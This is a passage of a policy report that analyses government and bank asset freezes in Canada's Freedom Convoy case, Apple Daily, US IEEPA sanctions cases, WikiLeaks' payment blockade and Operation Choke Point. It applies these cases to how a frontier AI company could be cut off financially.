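The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) and others challenged the government in the Federal Court, the trial court for cases against federal decisions. On January 23, 2024, when the accounts had been open again for 23 months, Judge Richard Mosley ruled that there had been no national emergency that could justify using the Act and that the decision to invoke it was unreasonable.

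The government appealed, and on January 16, 2026, almost four years after the Order, three judges of the Federal Court of Appeal (2026) unanimously agreed with Mosley. They held that invoking the Act was beyond the government's powers because the government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe that a national emergency or a threat to national security existed, as the Act defines them, or that existing laws could not deal with the protest. The Ontario court's order of February 10 helps explain the point about existing laws, because it had already frozen the largest remaining pool of donations without an emergency declaration. When a member of the committee asked why the government had not used court orders, Jacques replied that provincial courts could freeze assets under the Criminal Code but the federal government could not.

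The appeal judges also found that the Order had breached section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects people against unreasonable search and seizure. The government had always denied seizing anything. Jacques told the committee that a seizure takes property for a creditor, whereas the banks had only made the money inaccessible while its owner was breaking the rules.

The court based its finding on the searches that the Order authorized. Banks had to search their customers' records and report to the police any property they had "reason to believe" belonged to a designated person. They needed no warrant, and the Order set out no procedure for deciding who was a designated person. Government bodies could also give banks details about individuals if they thought this would help to apply the Order. The judges described how the scheme worked as "ad hoc and fraught with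 confusion".

A Canadian government can justify a breach of the Charter under section 1 if it had an important enough aim and limited the right no more than necessary. The court accepted that the aim was pressing and substantial, but the Order failed because it intruded on people's privacy more than it had to. Under this reasoning, a future government that faced a real emergency, asked a judge for warrants and told banks exactly how to identify the people concerned might well satisfy section 8. Those steps would take time, so the ruling could make the next Canadian freeze slower.

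The government argues that the measures were targeted, proportional, limited in time and compliant with the Charter. In its appeal brief, the Attorney General of Canada (2024) argued that the higher court owed no deference to Mosley's analysis. More recently, government lawyers accused the courts of "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight" (Bronskill, 2026, *Lower courts’ reasoning ‘neuters’ Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court*). The government can cite the public inquiry in its support. In a statement released by the Public Order Emergency Commission, Rouleau concluded that the cabinet had reasonable grounds to believe that an emergency existed and had met the Act's "very high threshold". He added that the facts behind this conclusion were not overwhelming and that reasonable people could disagree with it.

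The government asked the Supreme Court of Canada to take the case in March 2026, according to CFJC Today's *Feds appealing use of Emergencies Act during 'Freedom Convoy' at Supreme Court* (2026). In its application, the government identified three issues of public importance, according to Schmitz (2026) in *SCC asked to review FCA ruling that Ottawa wrongly declared nat'l emergency*. On October 22 the court agreed to hear the appeal and, as usual, gave no reasons. It will also hear cross-appeals from the CCLA and another civil liberties group, the Canadian Constitution Foundation. In *Emergencies Act Case* (2026), the CCLA promises to defend its "historic victory". Unless the court rules unusually fast, its judgment will come at least five years after the freeze, which lasted about a week.

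The victory has also done little for the people whose accounts the banks froze. They had their money back long before any judge ruled, and the Order protected the banks from lawsuits for complying. A court might have to decide whether that protection survives now that the measures behind it have been ruled unlawful. The end of the Order also did not guarantee that customers could keep their accounts. Department of Justice Canada's *Emergencies Act Measures* explains that banks could reactivate accounts in accordance with their customer agreements, so a bank could still use its usual right to close one.

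### Apple Daily, June 17 to 24, 2021

Apple Daily was a popular Hong Kong tabloid that supported the city's democracy movement. Its founder, Jimmy Lai, was in prison by the spring of 2021. Beijing had imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020. Rules under that law let the secretary for security freeze property by written notice, without first going to court, if there were reasonable grounds to suspect that the property was connected with a national security offense. Anyone who knowingly dealt with frozen property could go to prison for up to seven years.

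In May 2021 the authorities began by freezing Lai's controlling stake in Next Digital, the newspaper's parent company, and the bank accounts of three other companies he owned. Reuters reported that the security secretary, John Lee, had also written to HSBC and Citibank to warn them about the prison term. The newspaper did not yet seem to be in immediate danger. Next Digital told investors that it had HK$521.5 million (about $67 million) in cash at the end of March, enough to last about 18 months without more money from Lai.

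On June 17 about 500 police officers searched the newspaper's offices and arrested five executives, including the editor-in-chief. Police accused the executives of conspiring with foreigners by publishing articles that called for sanctions on Hong Kong and China. The authorities also froze HK$18 million (about $2.3 million) belonging to Apple Daily, its printing company and its internet company.

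The frozen HK$18 million was only about 3.5 percent of the cash that the group had reported in March. Even so, the newspaper could no longer pay its staff or suppliers, because the three companies that ran it could not use their accounts. Mark Simon, an adviser to Lai, told reporters that the group had funds but could not get at them, and that banks had rejected customers' attempts to pay money in. Any bank that helped the group move money from elsewhere would have had to be sure that the money was unconnected with the alleged offense, and its staff could have gone to prison if they were wrong.

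Next Digital's board asked the Security Bureau to release some of the money for wages and planned to decide on June 25 whether the newspaper would continue. But on June 23 the police arrested one of the newspaper's editorial writers, and that afternoon management announced that it would close, citing employees' safety and a shortage of staff. The last edition, with a print run of a million copies, came out on June 24. That was seven days after the raid, and the end-of-month wages the company had feared it could not pay were not yet due.

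Apple Daily might have closed soon even with full access to its money, because it had lost its editor-in-chief and much of its staff, and reporters were resigning for fear of arrest. But the freeze gave the board only days to act and made the 18 months of cash almost useless. The group's directors resigned in September, and in December a court ordered the company to be wound up.

A Hong Kong court convicted Lai and the three companies in December 2025, four and a half years after the freeze. The trial was about the alleged offenses, and even an acquittal would have come too late to save the newspaper.

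### What carries over to an AI firm

Apple Daily is the closer comparison for a frontier AI firm, because it was a company with a payroll, suppliers and paying customers. It also shows how little a large cash reserve protects a firm. A frontier AI firm may have billions of dollars, but it keeps most of that money in banks or in funds it reaches through banks. If those institutions refuse to make its payments, the firm is in much the same position as Next Digital, which had plenty of money on its balance sheet but could not spend it.

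In other respects an AI firm would probably last longer. Many of its senior staff are wealthy enough to miss several months' pay, which few Hong Kong reporters could have done. A cloud provider that has invested in the firm, or built data centers to serve it, would lose a great deal if the firm collapsed, so it might supply compute on credit for a few weeks if the law allowed. Apple Daily had no supplier with so much at stake. A government that wanted an AI firm to change its behavior would also usually want the firm to survive, whereas the Hong Kong government wanted Apple Daily gone, or was at least content to see it close.

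Because of the arrests, Apple Daily's seven days are a poor estimate of how fast a freeze works on its own, and better evidence of what a freeze can do when combined with criminal charges against the people in charge. A government willing to go that far against an AI firm would probably not need a freeze, since it could order the firm to shut down its models.

The Canadian case is less useful as evidence about companies, because the protesters had no payroll and the freeze hit individuals who could get their money back by going home. An AI firm might not be able to end a freeze so easily, especially if the government's demands were vague or kept changing. The case is more useful as evidence about banks. They began freezing accounts within two days, under a new law with a vague definition, and stopped almost as quickly when the police told them to. Nothing in the bankers' testimony suggests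 that a major bank held out for a court order. An AI firm would probably not get a long delay while its bank's lawyers studied the law.

Judges can rule faster than they did in Canada, where the government withdrew the Order after eight days. That left no frozen accounts for a court to release, so the case became much less urgent. A company whose accounts were still frozen could ask for a temporary injunction instead of waiting for a full judgment. Anthropic won one in under four weeks in 2026, though the measures it challenged did not affect its bank accounts. The strength of a US company's case against a freeze would depend on the limits set by US law.

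Four weeks is roughly one monthly pay cycle, so an AI firm that had just paid its staff when the freeze began might get an injunction before it missed a payday, if its lawyers would work on credit. Apple Daily's experience suggests that this may not be enough, because its staff began to leave before they had missed any wages. Engineers with offers from other labs could do the same, and unfreezing the firm's money would not bring them back.

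## What US law allows against an American company

A president who wanted to freeze an American AI firm's money would probably start with IEEPA, because it needs no vote in Congress. But Congress passed IEEPA to limit presidents. The Congressional Research Service reports that between 1945 and the early 1970s, presidents used an older law, the Trading with the Enemy Act, to block foreign payments, deter people from hoarding gold and restrict investment in US companies. Congressional committees then found that the country had officially been in an emergency for over four decades. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 and IEEPA a year later in response. The new laws kept most of the president's peacetime power over foreign property but attached conditions to it.

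### The three conditions

First, the president must declare a national emergency. This is easy to do, and Congress has difficulty ending the emergency because a resolution to do so needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts noted that dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force. The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis.

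Second, the emergency must concern an unusual and extraordinary threat to US security, foreign policy or the economy that "has its source in whole or substantial part outside the United States". A dispute between a San Francisco company and the Pentagon has no obvious foreign source. Government lawyers could look for one, such as foreign spies stealing the firm's models or a hostile state using those models to write malware. It is unclear how closely a judge would examine such a claim. The government argued in *Learning Resources* that courts cannot review a declaration of emergency, and the justices decided the case without settling the point.

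The firm might get more help from a less famous provision of IEEPA, under which the president may use the Act's powers only against the declared threat and not "for any other purpose". If officials had said in public that they were punishing the firm for turning down a contract, its lawyers would quote those remarks as evidence of another purpose. The firm could also claim retaliation for speech, as Anthropic did in 2026 and the National Rifle Association did in *NRA v. Vullo*.

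Third, the president's power to block covers property "in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". This is the hardest condition to meet for a company owned and run mostly by Americans.

IEEPA also has exceptions, including one that bars presidents from using it to stop the import or export of information. In 2020, two federal judges relied on this exception to halt restrictions on the video app TikTok. An AI firm could argue that a chatbot's answers are information too, which might protect its sales abroad but would do little to protect its payroll in California.

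### Which of an AI firm's assets are foreign

The foreign-interest condition applies to each piece of property, so an AI firm could have some assets that the president can clearly block and others that the president perhaps cannot.

Suppose a fund in Abu Dhabi owns 5 percent of the firm. The president could block the fund's shares because the fund has an interest in them. But the firm's bank account belongs to the firm, not its shareholders. Similarly, under OFAC's 50 percent rule, a blocked investor with a small stake does not make the whole company blocked. Government lawyers would reply that "any interest" includes indirect interests.

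The president has more legal grounds to act when the firm has foreign customers. A subscriber in Paris who has paid for a year of service has a claim on the firm, and the president could probably forbid the firm to serve that customer or accept further payments from them. Last year's subscription fees, now in the firm's New York account, are harder to describe as foreign property.

Ownership of a data center matters more than its location. If the firm rents a data center in Norway from a Norwegian company, both the lease and the rent are foreign property. A data center in Texas that belongs to a US cloud provider is not foreign property, unless its chips are collateral for a foreign lender's loan. The condition also covers wages owed to engineers who are foreign citizens, and AI firms employ many of them.

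Courts have sometimes read the condition generously. In 2002 a federal appeals court in Chicago rejected a claim by the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity that sent aid abroad, that IEEPA could not reach its money because it was an American corporation. The judges cared more about who could control and benefit from the money than about who had legal title to it. An AI firm's position is stronger, because it holds its money for its own business and not for people overseas. (The asset must also be property in the first place, which an appeals court held in 2024 that some of the code of the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash was not.)

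Redwood Research is therefore probably right that IEEPA would cover a frontier AI firm that tried to leave the country. The text published by OFAC also includes a separate power over foreign exchange and the export of currency and securities, and that power doesn't mention a foreign owner. If the firm stayed in the US, the Act would clearly let the president cut it off from foreign customers, investors and landlords. Freezing everything the firm owns would depend on a much broader reading of the Act.

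The firm's bank might not wait to find out which reading is correct, because a willful violation of IEEPA can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the bank received a blocking order, it would probably freeze the whole account and leave the firm to argue about which dollars were foreign.

The president could also target the firm indirectly, by declaring an emergency over a foreign hacking group and blocking the assets of the group and anyone who supported it. OFAC could then list the AI firm for selling services to the group. Since the September 11 attacks in 2001, the government has used this kind of order against several charities based in the United States, and two of them won rulings that an AI firm could cite in its defense.

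### Freezing first and investigating afterwards

In October 2001 the Patriot Act amended IEEPA to let the government "block during the pendency of an investigation". OFAC can now impose all the effects of a sanctions listing on an organization before deciding whether to list it. It can also show a reviewing judge classified evidence that the organization never sees. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the investigation.

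OFAC used this power on February 19, 2006, against KindHearts, a charity in Toledo, Ohio, which it suspected of supporting the Palestinian group Hamas. *KindHearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development, Inc. v. Geithner* (2009), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, recounts what happened. OFAC froze about $1 million in the charity's bank accounts, and federal agents took its records and computers the same day. The charity's lawyer objected by letter in April 2006. OFAC first acknowledged the letter in May 2007, when it announced a provisional decision to list KindHearts as a terrorist organization. The charity responded with 28 pages of argument and 1,369 pages of evidence, which OFAC later said it had "misplaced".

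For more than two years, OFAC refused to let the charity KindHearts pay lawyers from its own frozen money, and the charity's first lawyer resigned unpaid. A 2008 policy then allowed payments of up to $7,000 each to two lawyers for the trial stage, and the same amount again for dealing with OFAC. When KindHearts' new lawyers asked for $46,000 for almost three years' work, OFAC released $27,040.

KindHearts sued on October 9, 2008, and the same day won an order that stopped OFAC from listing it, although its money stayed frozen. In the main ruling ten months later, Judge James Carr held that a block is a seizure under the Fourth Amendment, because it stops owners from using their property even if they keep title to it. OFAC should therefore have obtained a warrant based on probable cause. The government objected that no court had required one in nearly a century of sanctions. Carr answered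 that the earlier cases mostly concerned foreign governments, which the Fourth Amendment does not protect. OFAC had also investigated KindHearts before the freeze, and nothing suggested that it had lacked the time to seek a warrant.

Carr held that OFAC had failed to tell the charity what it was accused of or give it a real chance to respond. He found no constitutional right to pay lawyers out of blocked funds, but ruled that OFAC had decided arbitrarily how much to release.

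None of this got KindHearts its money back. In his ruling on the remedy, *KindHearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development, Inc. v. Geithner* (2010), Judge Carr of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio gave the government another chance to justify the freeze. If it could show that it had reasonable grounds in 2006 to think KindHearts met the criteria for listing, it could keep the money frozen while OFAC finished the listing process. If the evidence was classified, the government could present it to him in private. Carr compared this to civil forfeiture, where courts let the government keep property it took without a proper hearing if it can justify the seizure later.

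The government opened settlement talks just before it was due to make that case, and never had to make it, according to the ACLU's *Government Settles Charity's Lawsuit Over Unconstitutional Terrorism Probe* (2012). The ACLU's *KindHearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development, Inc. v. Geithner et al* dates the settlement to November 2011, and the charity's lawyers announced it in May 2012, more than six years after the freeze. OFAC took KindHearts off its list of blocked organizations, and close to $1 million went to three aid organizations, including UNICEF. The government also paid $330,000 in legal costs. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Kindhearts for Charitable Humanitarian Development v. Paulsen* says the settlement required the charity to dissolve, but the agreement, as the ACLU quotes it, calls the closure the charity's independent decision. KindHearts had already been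 out of operation since the day of the freeze.

### A second charity and a narrower ruling

The other leading case began two years earlier, on February 19, 2004, when OFAC announced that it had blocked the assets of the Al Haramain Islamic Foundation, a charity in Ashland, Oregon, while it investigated. In September it listed the charity for alleged links to al-Qaeda. The charity asked OFAC to reconsider in early 2005, received no answer, and sued in August 2007. The Ninth Circuit first ruled in September 2011, more than seven and a half years after the freeze, and issued an amended opinion, *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. United States Department of the Treasury*, in 2012.

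The judges agreed with Carr that OFAC needed a warrant. They also found that OFAC had given the charity too little notice of the case against it, but they called this error harmless because better notice would not have changed the result. They upheld the listing itself and sent the case back to the trial court to decide what remedy, if any, the charity should get for the missing warrant. The Department of Justice (2012) told Congress that it would not appeal to the Supreme Court, partly because it was unclear whether the charity would get any relief.

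By then the charity had sold its prayer house in Ashland. Its head, Pete Seda, was convicted in a related tax case and sentenced to 33 months, according to the Charity & Security Network. The Ninth Circuit overturned that conviction in 2013 because prosecutors had not disclosed payments to a witness's family.

For an AI firm in San Francisco, *Al Haramain* is the more useful of the two rulings because it comes from the Ninth Circuit, which federal trial courts in California have to follow. OFAC would have to persuade a judge that it had probable cause to list the firm, and a disagreement over contract terms would not be enough. Trial judges in Washington, DC, have instead held that a block is not a seizure.

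When the Ninth Circuit amended its opinion, it added a footnote limiting the warrant rule to cases where OFAC lists a US organization located in the United States. The court left open whether the government needs a warrant when the president makes the listing by executive order, so a president who named the AI firm in the order itself could argue that the rule did not apply.

A large AI firm could sue within days, much sooner than the charities did. KindHearts waited 32 months and Al Haramain waited three and a half years, partly because they were trying to get answers from OFAC. The greater danger is that the firm would win its constitutional claims and still not get its money. Both charities showed that the government had violated the Constitution, but neither ruling required the government to unfreeze their accounts.

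### What the tariff ruling changed

In 2025 President Trump used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from almost every country. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources* that the Act does not allow this. The majority held that the power to "regulate" importation does not include the power to tax it, because Congress grants taxing powers explicitly and no earlier president had used IEEPA for tariffs.

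The ruling leaves the power to block intact. The majority listed blocking imports and prohibiting transactions among the powers IEEPA grants. The Daily Signal's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Tariffs Core to Trump Economic Agenda* quotes the dissenters as pointing out that nobody in the case disputed the president's power to ban all imports from a country. This supports Redwood Research's view that the ruling does not protect an AI firm from a freeze.

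However, the justices did not consider how far blocking can go against an American company. They declined to define even the limits of the president's power over imports. The majority described IEEPA's powers as ways of sanctioning foreigners or "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". An AI firm with customers in Europe fits the second description, but its lawyers could argue that the president may control only the foreign part of its business.

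As part of its reasoning, the Court noted that no president had previously used IEEPA for tariffs. The firm might similarly argue that no president has used it to shut down a leading American company over a domestic dispute. Roberts also argued that a president needs clear permission from Congress for a power of such economic importance, even in an emergency. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion, and it might carry less weight in a case about a freeze because it relied heavily on Congress's constitutional power to tax.

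The case also shows that winning in court may not bring immediate relief. Two trial courts ruled against the tariffs in May 2025, but both decisions were put on hold, so the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court ruled (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Importers could keep trading during those nine months if they paid the tariffs, but a company with frozen accounts would not have that option.

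### Criminal charges and tax debts

If the government could not find a foreign threat, it might look for a crime to charge the company with. Once a grand jury has indicted a company, prosecutors can ask a judge to restrain any property the company would forfeit if convicted. Before an indictment, they can ask for a seizure warrant instead. The judge can usually grant either request without hearing from the company. The Supreme Court held in 2014 that defendants cannot challenge the grand jury's finding of probable cause to free their money. Two years later, it ruled that the government may not restrain money that defendants need for a lawyer if that money is not traceable to the alleged crime.

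Megaupload, a file-sharing company registered in Hong Kong, shows how quickly seizures can shut down a business. On January 19, 2012, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment for racketeering, copyright infringement and money laundering. Authorities in several countries seized about $50 million in assets and the company's web addresses, and police in New Zealand arrested its founder, Kim Dotcom. The site went offline that day and the company never recovered. In 2015 a US judge ordered the forfeiture of the assets without a criminal trial, because the defendants had stayed abroad. New Zealand's justice minister did not sign Dotcom's extradition order until August 2024.

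Losing its servers and web addresses would probably have shut Megaupload down even if it had kept its money. Prosecutors had also spent a long time preparing the case, so the action was a little less quick than the raid made it look. An AI firm could in theory face a similar charge, since several have been sued over the copyrighted books and articles in their training data. But a criminal case requires proof that the infringement was willful, and prosecutors can generally restrain only money connected with the crime. They would have difficulty restraining the money of a firm whose cash came mostly from investors, unless they could also bring a racketeering or money laundering charge.

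The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can also demand unpaid tax immediately and levy a taxpayer's bank account without the usual 30 days' notice if it believes the taxpayer is about to leave the country, hide assets or become insolvent. The bank holds the money for 21 days and then hands it over to the IRS. The taxpayer can ask the IRS for a review and then sue, and the court is supposed to rule within 20 days.

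An IRS levy would be a poor way to stop an AI firm. The IRS can take only what it says the firm owes, and a company that loses money owes little income tax. A bank levy also takes only the money in the account when the bank receives the levy, so the firm could use later deposits until the IRS issued another. A 1998 law makes it a crime for the president or White House staff to ask the IRS to investigate a particular taxpayer.

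The table compares these powers as they would apply to a frontier AI firm based in the United States.

| Power | Trigger | Speed | Review by a judge | Fit to an AI firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA sanctions listing | A declared foreign threat, and a finding that the firm meets the order's criteria | Immediate once the government issues it | Usually afterwards; the Ninth Circuit requires a warrant when OFAC lists a US organization, but left open listings by the president | Strong for foreign-linked property; untested for all of a domestic firm's money |
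| IEEPA block during an investigation | OFAC says it is investigating a possible listing | Immediate | *KindHearts* requires a warrant, but lets the government justify the freeze later | Fast, but needs an existing sanctions program that could cover the firm |
| Criminal restraint or seizure | An indictment, or probable cause for a warrant | One day, after months or years of preparation | Before the freeze, usually without hearing the firm | Needs no foreign link, but does need a crime and money connected with it |
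| Emergency tax levy | Unpaid tax that the IRS fears it will not be able to collect | Days | Afterwards; a court should rule within 20 days of a suit | Weak unless the firm owes a very large tax bill |

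## Banks and card companies acting without a legal order: WikiLeaks and Operation Choke Point

The legal limits on freezing an American company's money apply when the government issues an order. If officials can get a bank to drop the company without an order, they don't have to find a foreign threat or ask a judge for a warrant. In December 2010, payment companies stopped serving WikiLeaks, a group that publishes leaked documents, although no court or sanctions office had told them to. WikiLeaks says it lost almost all its income. From 2013, in a program called Operation Choke Point, the Justice Department investigated banks over the customers they served, and banks closed the accounts of lawful businesses. Most of the companies on the program's unofficial blacklist borrowed from another bank instead.

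### Who dropped WikiLeaks, and why

In late November 2010 WikiLeaks began publishing from a collection of about 250,000 US diplomatic cables. On November 27, just before the first cables appeared, the State Department released a letter telling the group that it might hold documents supplied in violation of US law.

PayPal was the first large payment company to cut off WikiLeaks. Picayune Item's *PayPal cuts WikiLeaks from money flow* (2010) describes a notice dated December 3 in which PayPal cited its ban on customers who encourage or facilitate illegal activity. The Swiss bank PostFinance then closed an account of WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange, saying he had given a false address. Mastercard suspended payments on December 7. Visa Europe followed a day later and said it would investigate whether WikiLeaks had broken its operating rules, according to the BBC's *PayPal says it stopped Wikileaks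 payments on US letter*. Bank of America stopped handling payments to the group later that month. Amazon had already stopped hosting the group's website.

Daly (2014), in *Internet Privatization, WikiLeaks, and Free Expression*, compared the companies' explanations. Most said WikiLeaks had violated their terms of service, usually because they thought its activities were illegal or that it had no rights to the material. Mastercard said outright that the group was engaged in illegal activity, although no court had found this.

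PayPal vice-president Osama Bedier at first seemed to confirm that the government had been behind the decision. "State Dept told us these were illegal activities," he told a conference in Paris, as The Hindu reported. PayPal then explained that he had meant the State Department's published letter to WikiLeaks. PayPal's general counsel, John Muller, said the company had reviewed the account after the State Department publicized the letter, but that no government organization in the United States or abroad had contacted it (*Updated Statement about WikiLeaks from PayPal General Counsel, John Muller*). A State Department spokesman also denied that the department had written to PayPal.

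The clearest political pressure came from Senator Joe Lieberman, then chair of the Senate's Homeland Security Committee, who publicly called on companies to stop serving WikiLeaks. Tableau Software said it had removed charts of the leaked cables after his request. WikiLeaks cited documents from a European competition case as evidence that he had also spoken to the card companies, but his office told The New American, a conservative magazine, that neither he nor anyone on his staff had been in touch with Visa or Mastercard.

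Representative Peter King asked the Treasury to put WikiLeaks and Assange on its sanctions list. The Treasury declined in January 2011, saying it did not have evidence that they met the criteria. By then the payment companies had been refusing to process donations to WikiLeaks for a month.

The public record contains an open letter from the State Department, a senator's appeal and many angry statements by politicians, but no proven private request to a payment company. Public pressure may be enough to make such companies act. The State Department's letter was in the newspapers, where their lawyers could read it. PayPal and the card networks depend on licenses and on good relations with regulators in dozens of countries, and WikiLeaks brought them very little money.

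### What the cutoff cost

WikiLeaks relied mainly on donations, which are easy to interrupt because a donor whose card doesn't work may never come back and, unlike a customer with an unpaid invoice, owes nothing. DataCell, which processed card donations for the group in Iceland and Switzerland, said it had been taking in about €70,000 a day before the cutoff. WikiLeaks said the blockade had "destroyed 95% of our revenue". In October 2011 it suspended publishing to concentrate on raising money.

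These figures come from WikiLeaks and its contractor, and both had reasons to make the loss look large. The daily figure also dates from a time when the leaks led the news, and donations would probably have fallen afterwards even if every card had worked. Still, a steep fall is easy to believe, because the group had lost PayPal, Visa and Mastercard within a week. WikiLeaks suspended publishing only briefly and was releasing new material again by the end of 2011.

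PayPal released the money already in the account to the foundation that had been raising funds for WikiLeaks. WikiLeaks therefore lost future income but kept its savings, the reverse of what happened to Apple Daily.

WikiLeaks began accepting bitcoin in June 2011. Six months earlier, Bitcoin's inventor, known as Satoshi Nakamoto, had asked it not to, because he feared the attention would destroy the network, which was still tiny. Over the next several years the group's public address received roughly 4,000 bitcoin. Until early 2013 a bitcoin mostly traded for less than $20. At $20 each, all 4,000 would have been worth $80,000, or about one day's card donations on DataCell's figure. Bitcoin became important to WikiLeaks because the group held on to some of it while the price rose. In 2017 Assange sarcastically thanked the US government for pushing the group into an investment that he said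 had returned more than 50,000 percent.

Donors could still pay through intermediaries. Soon after PayPal stopped, a small mobile payment company, Xipwire, offered to pass on donations. Later the Freedom of the Press Foundation, a US nonprofit, began to take card donations on WikiLeaks' behalf. The foundation's *Beat the Financial Blockade* says that 5 percent of each donation goes to the foundation's costs and another 2 to 5 percent to the payment processor. It gives no total for what WikiLeaks received. The card networks handled these payments because the foundation was now the merchant. This was possible only because paying WikiLeaks was legal. If WikiLeaks had been under blocking sanctions, the foundation would have been breaking the law.

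An AI firm that lost its card acquirer without any government order could do something similar on a far larger scale. Cloud companies already resell AI firms' models and bill the customers themselves, so business customers could keep paying as long as the cloud company was willing to keep reselling.

### The case against Valitor

WikiLeaks had little chance of successfully suing the US government over a decision that private companies said was their own. Daly explains that the First Amendment restrains the government, not PayPal, and that a company's refusal to deal with a speaker may itself be protected speech. She cites earlier scholars who concluded that private refusals were a more effective way to contain the leak than a government ban, because they were harder to challenge in court.

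DataCell first tried competition law, complaining to the European Commission in July 2011 that the card companies had acted as a cartel or abused their dominance. In late 2012 the Commission issued a preliminary decision against DataCell. Officials reasoned that the refusal harmed WikiLeaks but not competition, since DataCell could still process payments for everyone else. They also accepted that the card companies probably had a legitimate reason to protect themselves from criminal liability and their brands from harm.

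DataCell had more success with contract law. In the summer of 2011 it had signed up with Valitor, Visa's partner in Iceland, and begun to take donations again, but Valitor closed the service within about a day. DataCell sued in Iceland and won in July 2012, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision on April 24, 2013. According to EDRi's *Iceland’s Supreme Court lifted the financial blocking of Wikileaks* (2013), Valitor had two weeks to resume processing donations or pay a fine of about €5,200 a day. Mastercard also reversed its position that year.

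WikiLeaks and DataCell then sued for damages. WL Central's *WikiLeaks and DataCell sue Visa/Valitor for 9 billion ISK* (2013), published on a site run by supporters, breaks down the claim of 9 billion Icelandic krónur. About €50 million of it was for lost donations, or €70,000 a day for nearly two years. Valitor's lawyer replied that there had been no loss because donors could always pay in other ways. In April 2019, almost eight years after Valitor's refusal, a Reykjavik court awarded about 1.2 billion krónur (roughly $10 million), most of it to WikiLeaks' publishing company. The award was 13 percent of the claim, which suggests that the loss was real but much smaller than WikiLeaks had said.

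A large AI firm could negotiate better terms than DataCell had, such as a long notice period before its bank or acquirer may leave. This would be a cheap way to protect the firm if a supplier became nervous about serving it. It would not help if a government ordered the supplier to stop, because such an order normally excuses the supplier from performing the contract.

### How Operation Choke Point worked

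Operation Choke Point used the government's power to investigate, whereas officials in the WikiLeaks affair had mostly made public statements. Lawyers in the Justice Department's civil division proposed the operation in November 2012 as a way to stop consumer fraud. Many fraudsters cannot open a business account at a bank, so they use a third-party payment processor, a company that submits withdrawals for hundreds or thousands of merchants through its own account. The bank may know the processor but none of the merchants. The department decided to target the banks and processors because there were far fewer of them than fraudsters.

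Between February and August 2013 the department issued 60 subpoenas. It relied on a 1989 law, passed after a wave of savings bank failures, that lets it seek civil penalties for fraud "affecting a federally insured financial institution". The law also lets it demand documents and testimony without a judge's approval. Congress had mainly aimed the law at people who defraud banks, but the department argued that a bank that helps a fraudulent merchant also affects itself by taking on risk. *The Department of Justice's "Operation Choke Point"* (2014), a report by the House Oversight Committee's Republican staff, quotes an internal memo in which the department admitted that the banks under investigation had not suffered any actual losses.

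In the summer of 2011 the FDIC, which supervises thousands of mostly small banks, had published a journal article about payment processors that named 30 kinds of merchant associated with high-risk activity. Some, such as Ponzi schemes, were frauds by definition, but the list also included legal businesses such as dating services, payday lenders (which make small, expensive loans due on the borrower's next payday), and dealers in coins, tobacco, firearms and fireworks. The article was not official policy, but when the subpoenas began to arrive, a bank's compliance department could easily treat it as a list of customers to drop.

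A bank earns little from a small customer and can lose a lot by keeping one. Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina, the first bank the Justice Department sued in Operation Choke Point, had earned about $850,000 in fees from a payment processor. In early 2014 it agreed to pay $1.2 million and accept limits on such business, and it had to pay its own lawyers as well. A gun shop's checking account might bring in a few thousand dollars a year. Even if the bank thinks an investigation is very unlikely, it can avoid the risk by closing the account, and the law doesn't require it to explain why.

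The House report quotes some of the explanations that customers did get. Bank of America told one business that it had considered "current regulatory trends affecting your industry". Hancock Bank said that it could not manage an account at the level of scrutiny its regulators required for that type of business. A bank in Miami dropped an online firearms dealer and told the owner that it objected to his industry, not to him. The banks did not accuse these customers of anything in the letters, so the customers had no allegation to rebut.

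The planners counted on banks being cautious. The original proposal said that banks would be "sensitive" to the risk of an investigation and would examine their customers at once. A status report from September 2013 noted that many banks had stopped processing payments for online payday lenders and called this "a significant accomplishment". The report acknowledged that some of those lenders might be legitimate, but said it was up to them to persuade the banks.

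### Did the department target lawful businesses?

Three official bodies investigated the operation and came to different conclusions. The House Oversight Committee's staff concluded that the department's real aim was to deny lawful merchants access to banking, with online payday lenders as the main target. Their best evidence was the department's own settlement proposals, which had included bans on doing business with whole categories of company, including payday lenders. In its second report, *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's (FDIC) Involvement in 'Operation Choke Point'* (2014), the committee accused FDIC officials of opposing payday lending on personal grounds and of discussing how to make sure banks would "get the message".

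The Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates the department's own lawyers, cleared the Choke Point lawyers in July 2015. It found that relatively few of the subpoenas concerned payday lenders, and that the lawyers had specific evidence of consumer fraud for each one that did. According to the Department of Justice, courts had accepted its reading of the 1989 law. The office did find that some staff had a low opinion of payday lenders. According to The Daily Signal, they were "clearly pleased" by the effect on the industry. But American Banker's *Choke Point Lawyers Treated Lenders Properly* reports that the office found no attempt to improperly pressure banks into dropping lawful customers. A department spokesman said the review confirmed what the department had always said, that each investigation was based on evidence of consumer fraud.

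The third review, the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *The FDIC's Role in Operation Choke Point* (2015), examined 23 banks. It describes the agency's part in the operation as "inconsequential" and reports no evidence that the FDIC had used the list to pick out banks. Officials had not pressed any bank in the sample to drop a gun dealer or a tobacco shop. But FDIC staff had used what they called moral suasion, meaning informal persuasion by an examiner, to discourage banks from processing payments for payday lenders. In two cases they did so in writing and gave the risk to the bank's reputation as the main reason.

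The FDIC disliked these businesses before Choke Point. The few banks it supervised that made payday loans had stopped by 2006 under its guidance and pressure. It also informally asked three banks to give up refund anticipation loans, which are advances on a customer's tax refund. When they refused in early 2011, the FDIC sent hundreds of examiners on unannounced visits to 250 tax preparers in 36 states to look for evidence against one of the banks. All three had given in by April 2012. ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC Watchdog Finds Major Flaws in Refund Loan Supervision* (2016) reports that the inspector general later called this use of the agency's powers "aggressive and unprecedented".

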